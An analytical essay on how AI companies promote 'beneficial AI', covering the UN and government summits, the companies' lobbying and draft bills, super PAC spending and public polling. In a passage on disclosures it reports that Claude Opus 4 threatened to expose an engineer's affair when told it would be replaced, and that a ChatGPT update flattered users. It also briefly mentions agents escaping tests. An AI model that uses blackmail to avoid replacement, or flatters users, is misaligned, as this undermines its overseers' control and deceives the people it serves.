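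Technology companies sponsor the summit, and their executives speak at it. The companies benefit from the UN's good name. The ITU has little power over AI companies, but a popular summit gives it a role in the subject. UN officials also want help with the organisation's development goals, so they have good reason to invite the people who build the technology.

In July 2025 the summit's organisers asked Abeba Birhane, a keynote speaker and researcher who wants to drop the label "AI for good" altogether, to change her slides. Birhane reported that about two hours before her talk they told her to remove references to Palestine and Israel and to replace "genocide" with "war crimes". They also objected to a slide accusing Meta of illegally downloading data. She gave an edited version of the talk and later published her account.

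Birhane's account does not show that a sponsor asked for the cuts. A UN agency has its own reasons to avoid having a speaker accuse a member state of genocide, and its staff might have worried about the legal risk of the slide on Meta. Even so, the organisers removed criticism of a technology company from a talk about whether AI does good. They had also invited a well-known critic to give a keynote, which suggests they were open to some criticism.

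### From "safety" to "impact"

Governments began a separate series of summits in 2023, and their titles and declarations moved from danger towards opportunity within three years.

| Summit | Title | Risk and opportunity in the main declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, UK, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Opens with "enormous global opportunities", then deals mostly with risk |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Puts safety, innovation and inclusivity side by side |
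| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Deals mainly with access, jobs, energy use and innovation, with safety as one aim among many |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Deals mainly with access, growth and social good; secure and trustworthy AI is one of seven themes |

The summits' focus did change, but less than their titles suggest. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed a document that began by praising AI's potential for human wellbeing, then warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Paris, the signatories still wanted AI to be safe and trustworthy, and they addressed harms that Bletchley had treated only lightly, such as energy use. Someone who worries mainly about losing control of advanced AI would see this as a retreat from addressing risk, while a trade unionist might see it as overdue attention to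 the right risks.

Work on catastrophic risk also continued outside the declarations. The governments at Bletchley had commissioned a scientific report on AI safety from a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The panel published full editions shortly before the Paris and Delhi summits. Its findings were available to every delegation, but they no longer determined the agenda.

### Did companies cause the shift?

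Companies attended all four summits, and critics objected from the start. Before Bletchley, unions and human rights groups warned in Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* that a few corporations were trying to shape the rules while the people most affected by AI had been "marginalised". Yet Bletchley was the summit that focused most on danger. Companies also attended Delhi, so their presence alone cannot explain why the two summits' declarations differ.

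The companies also disagreed about the summits' direction. In Seoul, 16 of them, including Google, Meta, IBM and OpenAI, promised to publish plans for handling severe risks from their models. After the Paris summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it a "missed opportunity" and wanted more urgency about such risks. Others were happier with the new emphasis, which helped companies that sell AI services. It also helped developers of open models, who had the most to lose from strict controls on what they release.

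Parts of the Paris text are hard to attribute to large American companies. It called for innovation that avoids "market concentration", which Google or Microsoft would be unlikely to request. The governments also had many motives of their own. France wanted investment and a stronger domestic industry, and President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of mostly private investment in AI in France. France had chosen the title "AI Action Summit" before Donald Trump won the US election in November 2024, so his victory cannot explain the name.

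Trump's victory helps explain what happened in Paris. Vice-President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and the United States refused to sign the statement. Britain also refused, partly because it wanted the statement to include more about national security. Britain's complaint suggests that companies had not simply persuaded governments to talk about benefits.

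India had different priorities again. Most countries have no company that builds the most capable models, and many worry more about going without AI than about losing control of it. More than 80 countries endorsed the Delhi declaration, about three times as many as had signed at Bletchley. A larger group with more developing countries would probably have given more attention to access and growth even without advertising from technology companies.

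Corporate influence could still have worked through these national interests. The French AI company Mistral, which had a former digital minister among its advisers, opposed strict European rules for models like its own in 2023, and the French government took a similar position. Mistral may have persuaded the government, or ministers may have already wanted a French competitor to OpenAI and needed little persuading. It is similarly unclear how much companies influenced governments at the summits. The governments' own motives are enough to explain most of the shift, though the companies' branding probably made it easier by giving ministers hopeful examples and respectable language to describe them.

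## Do firms that warn of AI's dangers also brand themselves as beneficial?

OpenAI and Anthropic each promise that their AI will help humanity and warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. These warnings don't fit easily with the theory that firms use beneficial-AI branding to calm the public, since a company that wanted only to reassure people would be unlikely to tell them its product might escape control. But warnings may still help a company by making its product sound powerful or by winning it favourable laws.

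### How the promise and the warning fit together

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, "benefits all of humanity". In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with any like-minded, safety-conscious project that came close to building such AI first, and to help that project instead. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

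Dario Amodei signed it too. He and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its main selling point. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes the dangers of AI, as a counterpart to an earlier essay on its benefits that he wrote to give people "something inspiring to fight for". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he listed AI companies among the dangers and admitted that this was "somewhat awkward" for the head of one.

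In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A few paragraphs later, he warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

An argument about who should build AI connects the two messages. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI, so a careful company can make the world safer by taking part. He says it can also start a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy its precautions. On this view, the more dangerous AI is, the more it matters that a company like Anthropic is among the leaders. The warning is therefore part of Anthropic's brand. Amodei says that a good reputation attracts staff, and that he asks recruits to tell the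 companies they turned down which responsible practice won them over. He also concedes that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

### Is public-benefit status ethics washing?

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since it was founded. OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into one in October 2025, under the control of the original nonprofit. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its founding documents. Delaware law, which governs both companies, requires directors to balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects.

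The management scholar Marquis (2025), in *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, calls public benefit corporation status "a wildly successful form of ethics-washing". He objects that Anthropic's stated aim, to "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run", is so vague that a company could use it to justify almost anything. Delaware law does not require these companies to set measurable goals. They have to report on their public benefit every two years, but not to the public. Only shareholders can sue if the directors neglect the public benefit, and the people harmed by AI are mostly not shareholders. Marquis wants companies to write specific goals with deadlines into their governing documents, and independent auditors to check them.

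Marquis is right that the law requires little of a public benefit corporation. If Anthropic's directors had to choose between releasing a model in November and testing it until January, a court would normally accept either decision, provided they were informed, had no conflict of interest and acted within reason. The status lets directors turn down profit but doesn't oblige them to. That still helps directors who want to wait. Anthropic has also given a separate trust, which Marquis does not discuss, the power to choose some of its directors. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company.

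His evidence is weaker on whether the status has helped companies avoid oversight. He names no regulator who held back because of it. OpenAI had to negotiate with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it could restructure, though they were involved because OpenAI was a charity. His main example of a misbehaving public benefit corporation is Elon Musk's xAI, but xAI had given up the status more than a year earlier, as CNBC reported the month after his article. The mistake undermines the example but supports his wider point, because it suggests that a company can drop the status without the public noticing.

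### Three explanations for the warnings

Companies might warn about AI because they believe the danger is real and will pay to reduce it. They might also be advertising, since warning that a product could end the world makes it sound more impressive than admitting that it invents court cases. Or they might want rules that large, established firms can afford and newcomers cannot. After several AI companies asked for limits in December 2026, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that perhaps they just wanted to "cement their market position". The blogger saanyaojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects this kind of suspicion about Amodei and thinks he feels a duty to describe what is coming.

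Each explanation predicts different conduct:

| If the warnings are | The firm should | It should not |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere and costly | Accept delays, lost sales and binding rules on its own products | Ask for weaker rules in private than in public |
| Advertising | Warn most when it has something to sell, and stress power over faults | Hold back a finished product, or publish faults that make it look unreliable |
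| A bid for rules that incumbents can bear | Support expensive tests and licences that apply to everyone | Support rules that spare small firms and fall on the largest |

These motives can coexist. An executive may be frightened of AI, notice that saying so impresses investors, and prefer a law the company can accept. A founder's sincerity is hard to judge from outside. It is easier to study what the company asks for in private, because documents sometimes leak or become public under freedom-of-information laws.

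People who think the warnings are advertising often cite GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company withheld the full version for fear of misuse, and newspapers reported that it was too dangerous to release. OpenAI released it that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding the model brought the company a great deal of attention at little cost, but a cautious laboratory that was unsure of the risks would have done the same. Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 was similarly ambiguous, because a model's skill at hacking is both a danger and a selling point. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes "a remarkable shift" in the policy debate after the announcement, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had dismissed such risks. If so, a company's description of its own product made officials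 take AI risk more seriously.

### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels and in the states

Before Altman proposed licences to the US Senate in May 2023, OpenAI had lobbied European Union officials to keep its general-purpose systems out of the "high risk" class in the draft AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Time magazine reported the lobbying that June, based on documents it obtained from the European Commission. The draft placed its strictest duties, such as human oversight, on high-risk systems. In a seven-page paper of September 2022, OpenAI argued, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but conceded that customers might put it to high-risk uses. It also opposed an amendment that would have covered AI whose text or images people could mistake for human work.

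The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave general-purpose systems separate, lighter duties instead of treating them as high risk in themselves. OpenAI told Time it had supported this approach, and campaigners concluded that the company had got what it asked for. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI may not have caused the result.

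OpenAI replied that it had given its comments at the request of EU policymakers and still supported the EU's goals. Its two positions are also less contradictory than they look. Altman's licences were meant for future models above some threshold of ability, whereas the EU's rules would have covered products OpenAI was already selling. Someone can believe that GPT-3 is fairly safe and that a distant successor might not be. But the distinction was convenient for OpenAI, because it let the company warn about future systems while opposing rules on its current ones.

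OpenAI made a similar distinction between federal and state law. In August 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and undergo audits, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophes. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks. Two former employees replied that Altman had called for regulation but opposed it once it was actually proposed. The governor vetoed the bill. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI developers from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. That August it asked California to treat companies that followed certain federal or European arrangements as complying with the state's rules. At the time, its president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a super PAC that favours one national framework. A single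 federal standard is a reasonable goal, but Congress had not passed one, so blocking the state laws would have left few binding rules on catastrophic risk.

Anthropic was more willing to accept state laws. It asked for a weaker SB 1047, obtained several changes, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a milder California law that puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company trying to burden newcomers would have little reason to support that design. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Amodei called the company's approach pragmatic in a December 2026 post and said it had sought the strictest rules that could pass. He noted that both opponents of regulation and some safety advocates had criticised it.

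### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay comparing frontier models (the most capable ones) to airplanes. He wanted mandatory testing and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that failed high safety standards. The best test of Anthropic's sincerity came on 16 October, when Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress.

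The draft was much weaker. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), it would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. A company could release a model unless the Commerce Department proved its case in federal court, whereas an airline cannot fly a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it.

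Outside evaluators would test the models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026). The evaluators would have to register but would not need a licence.

Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Republican and a Democrat, had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, sets out four main objections:

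- **Evaluators:** The FRONTIER Act has standards and licences for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- **Courts:** A judge would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.
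- **State action:** The draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law.
- **Updating:** Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. Since the draft also overrode state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could have tightened the rules.

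Hashim also says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. The draft's pre-emption of state law was mostly similar to the FRONTIER Act's. Pre-emption had also troubled Bullock in July. He judged another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, to be the best framework so far but harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws.

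Anthropic at first defended the draft bill. A spokesperson told Politico that it represented proposals the company had been advocating since June, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Days later, Anthony Cimino, the head of its federal affairs team, gave a more apologetic reply, reproduced at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino wrote that congressional offices had asked what Anthropic's ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He called the power to halt a model "substantial" and said it should be guarded against abuse, but agreed that the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever did. He said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. *Anthropic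 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company also promised to rewrite the wording on pre-emption, which it called "not precise enough".

Cimino had compared the court procedure to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and worries about its risks, objected that a workplace accident does limited damage, whereas losing control of an advanced AI could be permanent. He thought the government should therefore be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court afterwards. He also thought a bill in circulation amounted to a statement of what a company would settle for.

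In his December post, Amodei admitted that Anthropic should not have presented the text as what looked like a complete bill and that its pre-emption clause was too broad, ifeng.com (凤凰网) reported. He denied that the company had given up on stricter rules. His account is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's first statement, in which the company offered the draft as policy for Congress to enact.

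The draft is evidence against the view that Anthropic would ask for the same rules in private as in public. It also doesn't fit the theory that the company wanted to burden its rivals well, because cheap, self-certified audits would keep few companies out of the market. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic was protecting itself from the government. Mowshowitz notes that officials had already forced down one of Anthropic's own models, Fable 5, in an ad hoc way, so the company had good reason to want a judge involved. Anthropic could have believed everything it said about the danger of AI and still written a bill that made its own models hard to stop.

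### The November proposals and the charge of capture

Amodei went back to asking for strong rules on 30 November 2026, when he published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes five proposals for legislation: risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, mandatory outside testing, evaluators with "roughly employee-like access" inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on how fast the industry as a whole advances. The speed limit might take the form of a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one. These proposals differ from the October draft on the points that had angered critics:

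| Question | Draft bill, October | Amodei's proposals, November and December |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models? | Registered evaluators without licences | Government agencies, or evaluators they license |
| When can the government block one? | When a court finds an imminent risk above the damage threshold | When it poses an unacceptable risk, after a defined administrative process |
| What happens to state laws? | Congress overrides many of those on frontier AI | Federal law is mainly a minimum that states can exceed |

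Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may have told Congress one thing and the public another. Cimino had said the newest ideas on pacing were not ready to be written into legislation. That explains why the draft had no speed limit, but licensed evaluators are not a new idea, and the FRONTIER Act already included them.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Parts of the plan would help Anthropic. A limit on the industry's pace favours whoever is ahead when it starts. Karpf (2026) had pointed out in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, which means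 training a cheaper model on a stronger one's output. Both measures would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

Other parts of the plan fit Sacks's charge less well. The government would gain the power to block Anthropic's own products and training runs, and outsiders would work inside the company's offices. Rivals that would lose more than Anthropic if the companies' current ranking were frozen had also backed the general idea. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period in September. In December OpenAI's leaders said that laboratories should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. All these companies are incumbents, so they may still share an interest in keeping newcomers out. But the rules target frontier models, and a newcomer that can afford to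 train one can probably afford the audits.

The word "capture" is premature because nobody has enacted the plan. Sacks would also have to show that slowing down is bad for the public, and people who expect great danger from rapid progress think the opposite. Karpf has a more useful objection, which accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but holds that the head of the leading company should not decide how the industry is governed. Amodei partly agrees, writing in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

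If the warnings are advertising, they have not been popular in Washington. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Curi (2026) wrote in *Washington's message to AI execs* that AI executives were becoming "a monumental political liability". Customers and investors may react differently.

### Safety techniques as a reason not to regulate

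A company can also use its safety work to resist oversight without warning about AI's dangers. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that technical protections can also be used to influence the law. Some, such as encryption, synthetic data and federated learning, help a company place its activities outside existing law. Others, including safety evaluations, alignment techniques and the open release of models, can draw regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

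Federated learning is a good example because it does protect users' data. A company that wants to train a phone keyboard to predict the next word could collect what millions of people type. With federated learning, each phone instead trains a copy of the model on its owner's typing and sends back only the changes to the model's settings, which the company combines. The messages stay on the phone, so a thief who broke into the company's servers would not find them. The company can then argue that it never collected personal data and that much of privacy law does not apply.

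That conclusion goes too far. Researchers have shown that someone who sees the changes can sometimes reconstruct parts of the original data. The technique also doesn't limit how the company uses the finished model, which might help it target advertisements at people who thought their typing was private. A regulator who accepted "the data never leave the phone" as a complete answer would stop asking about both problems.

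Yew and Judge discuss what these techniques can be used for, but do not establish how often companies use them that way. Their argument applies well to Anthropic's draft bill, which would have replaced many state rules with evaluations paid for by the companies. But regulators need evaluations too, and could not enforce Amodei's November proposals without them. An evaluation strengthens oversight if officials can act on a bad result, but weakens it if the company offers the test as a reason for officials not to intervene.

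### Delays and embarrassing findings

Some of the companies' conduct has cost them money. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became widely known, while Anthropic did not release Claude until the following March. A company interested only in advertising itself would not have given up that opportunity. More recently, Anthropic delayed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and alignment. It has also begun waiting 14 days before letting a new model do research on improving later ones, though this is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei suggests requiring by law, and Anthropic can abandon the practice at any time.

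OpenAI apparently did not keep its 2023 pledge to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling AI more capable than people. Within a year it had disbanded the team responsible for the research, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.

Both companies also publish unflattering findings about their models. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 often threatened to expose an engineer's affair when it was placed in a fictional office and told that it would be replaced. This finding is embarrassing, but it also makes the model sound clever, so publishing it could still have been advertising. OpenAI's account of a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively is harder to read as publicity, because the company admitted releasing the update even though some of its testers had felt something was wrong. However, millions of users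 had already noticed the flattery, so OpenAI had little choice about discussing it.

The most informative disclosures are ones that outsiders could not have made and that don't improve a product's reputation. Evaluators with employee-like access could produce more of them, because they would see failures that a company might prefer not to disclose. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Amodei wrote in December that it would soon become clear whether the company supports what it has said it will. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, so Anthropic may soon have to take a position on a bill that would license evaluators and let officials stop its models.

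## Have advertising and press coverage changed what the public thinks?

AI investors and executives began paying for large political advertising campaigns in the United States in 2025. Leading the Future, the best-funded network, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. A rival network that Anthropic supports wants stronger safeguards. Many Americans were uneasy about AI before this advertising started, and polls showed they still were in 2026. The polls give no sign that the industry's advertising reassured people, although worry might have grown faster without it.

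### Who paid for Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, by its own account. NOTUS lists its main donors that year as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI company Perplexity. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, eventually gave $25 million each. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

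The committee said the whole network raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found only $50.8 million in the election filings. Some of the difference is probably money for nonprofits, which do not have to name their donors, and some may have been pledges.

Pledged donations are not always made. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported that Brockman had told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to make a second gift of that size. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that OpenAI employees had objected. They add that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and that its super PACs had spent $28.4 million by mid-October, about a fifth of the announced $140 million.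 The amount spent, plus whatever the nonprofits spent, is a better guide to how much advertising voters saw than the announced total.

### What Build American AI told people

The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, buys advertisements about issues instead of candidates. It planned to spend "eight figures" (at least $10 million) by spring 2026, according to a person familiar with the plans cited in Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. It mainly asked for one federal standard in place of separate state laws. Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who run Leading the Future, also used beneficial-AI branding for an openly political purpose, promising to "aggressively highlight the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities".

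Some of the advertisements, including one that read "Congress must act now", sounded as though the group wanted more regulation. But the only mention of regulation on the group's website, apart from its privacy policy, was in a template letter asking legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations", according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. A viewer who wanted Congress to pass strict rules could have signed up without realising that the group wanted something else.

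Build American AI boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer found that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000, or roughly a dollar a name, on Google and Meta advertisements that asked people to give their contact details to help America "beat China" and keep jobs at home. The people on the list seem to be real, but typing in an email address takes little commitment. The list is evidence that some people saw the advertisements and responded, but those who already agreed were the most likely to sign, so it doesn't show that anybody changed their mind.

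A list like this can still be useful. The cryptocurrency industry had built a similar one, and its lobbyists used it to tell politicians about "crypto voters", not just a few rich executives. Brad Carson called Build American AI's list "vaporware", but he helps to lead the rival network and had an interest in belittling the list.

The group also reportedly paid social media influencers. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which summarises an investigation by WIRED, describes a campaign in which influencers promoted American AI and warned that China's progress could endanger American jobs, privacy and national security. These warnings are about the risks of AI from foreign companies. Someone who accepted them might become more afraid of AI in general and still want fewer rules for American developers.

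By August 2026 the main public dispute was over data centres. *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (Curi, 2026) reported that Build American AI, which had about $50 million in the bank, had announced a campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The group said that construction "must benefit communities first" and praised the governor of Texas for making companies pay for what they consume. Its founders had talked about opportunity and misinformation the year before, but now they were conceding part of their opponents' case. The public therefore seems to have influenced the advertising at least as clearly as the reverse.

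Birhane and colleagues cite a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign that Meta ran under its own name, presenting data centres as a boon to farming towns in Iowa and New Mexico. A data centre may well bring a town tax revenue and construction work, but residents elsewhere who saw the advertisements would still need to know how it affected the local water supply and electricity bills, and how many permanent jobs it created.

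### The campaigns for more regulation

People who saw these messages may also have seen opposing ones. Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and transparency, had more than $50 million in April 2026. Its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which had given it $20 million. Three super PACs work with it, one for each party and one for both. Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation collected "vast resources", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Amodei also gave $1 million, and that Anthropic has given a related nonprofit millions of dollars on the condition that none of it goes to elections.

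Public First presents its work as a fight against "Big Tech". That is an odd description for a group funded by Anthropic, and Transformer treats it as spin, similar to Build American AI calling its supporters "grassroots". Other groups on this side are less tied to a single company, such as the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as workers and activists.

By late June, safety campaigners had spent nearly $28 million and opposing groups such as Leading the Future had spent $22 million, according to Transformer's count, cited in Fortune (2026). If both campaigns persuaded some people, their effects may have partly cancelled out. Polls could therefore show no change even if both sides' advertising worked.

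### Whom reporters quote

Companies also reach the public through unpaid news coverage, and two studies suggest that reporters rely on them heavily. *Reframing AI in Civil Society* (Tanner and Bryden, 2023), as cited by Birhane and colleagues, analysed 1,000 media articles about AI and found that corporate figures were by far the most quoted. Nobody from civil society was among the 25 people or organisations quoted most often. Barakat's *Selective perspectives* (2024) examined The New York Times and found that technology company representatives accounted for 67% of quotations and civil society representatives for 6%. The newspaper also tended to describe the industry representatives as "experts" and those from civil society as "sceptics".

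A ranking of the most quoted names can make civil society look weaker than it is. Hundreds of articles may quote the industry's few famous executives, while charities and campaign groups are numerous and mostly obscure. If reporters quoted 200 campaigners five times each, the campaigners would have 1,000 quotations, but perhaps none would make the top 25. Barakat's percentages avoid this problem because they include everyone in a category, but they come from one newspaper.

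Neither count shows that the coverage was favourable. A reporter writing about a new chatbot has to quote the company that made it, and may do so to contradict it. Executives also warn about AI. When Altman says that AI could cause human extinction, a researcher would count that as a corporate quotation, even though it is unlikely to reassure readers. Being quoted most reliably gives companies some control over which subjects are covered. They can get reporters to discuss next year's model, while a tenant whom screening software has wrongly rejected may never speak to a journalist.

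The labels used in coverage could plausibly influence opinion too. A reader who meets an "expert" and a "sceptic" in the same article may trust the expert more, even if the sceptic has studied the software for longer. But these studies analysed articles and did not measure what readers believed afterwards.

### What the polls found

When Pew Research Center first asked Americans in 2021 about AI's growing use in daily life, 37% were more concerned than excited. The share was 38% in late 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and was 50% in 2025. Companies promoted beneficial AI throughout this period and for years before it, but concern still rose sharply. The super PAC Leading the Future was formed two years after the rise, so its advertising could not have caused it.

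Demand for regulation was high when the paid campaigns began. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 71% of American adults wanted more regulation of the AI industry. In Britain, where American super PACs do not campaign, 72% of people in a 2025 survey said stronger regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, according to Birhane and colleagues. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the British result suggests that people can want regulation without being advertised to about it.

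During the 2026 primaries, Leading the Future published a more favorable poll, an online survey of 1,000 registered voters by RMG Research. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* reports that 52% of respondents expected AI to have a positive impact and 36% a negative one, with Republicans the most optimistic. The group chose whether to publish the result and would have had little reason to publish an unfavorable one, though the poll may still be accurate.

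The same Axios article cites a Gallup poll in which only 18% of Americans aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI. The two polls had different respondents and different questions, so their results need not conflict. A 60-year-old voter may expect AI to help doctors, while a 20-year-old student may expect it to take the job she is training for. That student might still tell a pollster that AI will benefit the country overall.

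Opinion about data centres was more one-sided. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports another Gallup poll, in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their own area, mainly out of concern for the environment and quality of life. In October 2026, a month before the midterm elections, AP-NORC found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast.

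These results count against any claim that the advertising had made Americans comfortable with AI. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants limits on political spending, argues that AI donors have drowned out the concerns of ordinary people. The donors may have more access to politicians, but the results show that they have not stopped people from forming or expressing a different opinion.

### Why a trend cannot measure the advertising

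The polls cannot show what Americans would have thought without the advertisements. Between August 2025 and October 2026, companies also released much stronger models, AI agents escaped from tests, and towns fought over data centres. Any of these could have changed opinion more than the advertisements did. An improvement in the polls might also come from people using AI rather than from publicity. According to Axios, Leading the Future itself believes that people become less gloomy about AI when they use it.

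A successful campaign can also look like a failure because campaigners choose where and when to advertise. Suppose that a group advertises in a state because a fight over a new data centre has just begun there. Opposition to data centres rises from 50% to 60%, but would have reached 65% without the advertisements, so they reduced it by five percentage points. If opposition stayed at 50% in a neighbouring state where the group didn't advertise, the advertisements would appear to have backfired. Build American AI went into Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin after the backlash had started, so a simple before-and-after comparison there would have this problem.

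Ordinary polls are too coarse to detect small effects. With 1,000 respondents, the usual margin of error is about three percentage points, and for a change between two such polls it is more than four. If an advertising campaign persuaded 1% of American adults, or more than two million people, the polls would probably miss it.

A group could run a better test by tossing a coin for each of 40 local television markets, advertising only where it landed heads, and then asking people in all 40 markets the same questions. Since chance alone would decide which markets got the advertisements, the researchers could attribute to the advertisements any difference larger than chance would normally produce. They would need to repeat the survey some weeks later to learn whether the effect lasted, and publish the result whatever it was.

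### What the midterm elections add

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to Stan. At first they seemed to be doing well. During the summer, CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, and that Public First had won all but one of its races.

Win rates like these are weak evidence of persuasion, because a super PAC can choose candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. AI groups also preferred safe seats in the autumn. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending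 had gone to contested races in the general election.

The contested races are more informative, though still hard to interpret. The results below come from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The two sources give different totals for South Carolina.

| Race | Money from AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First spent about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
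| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
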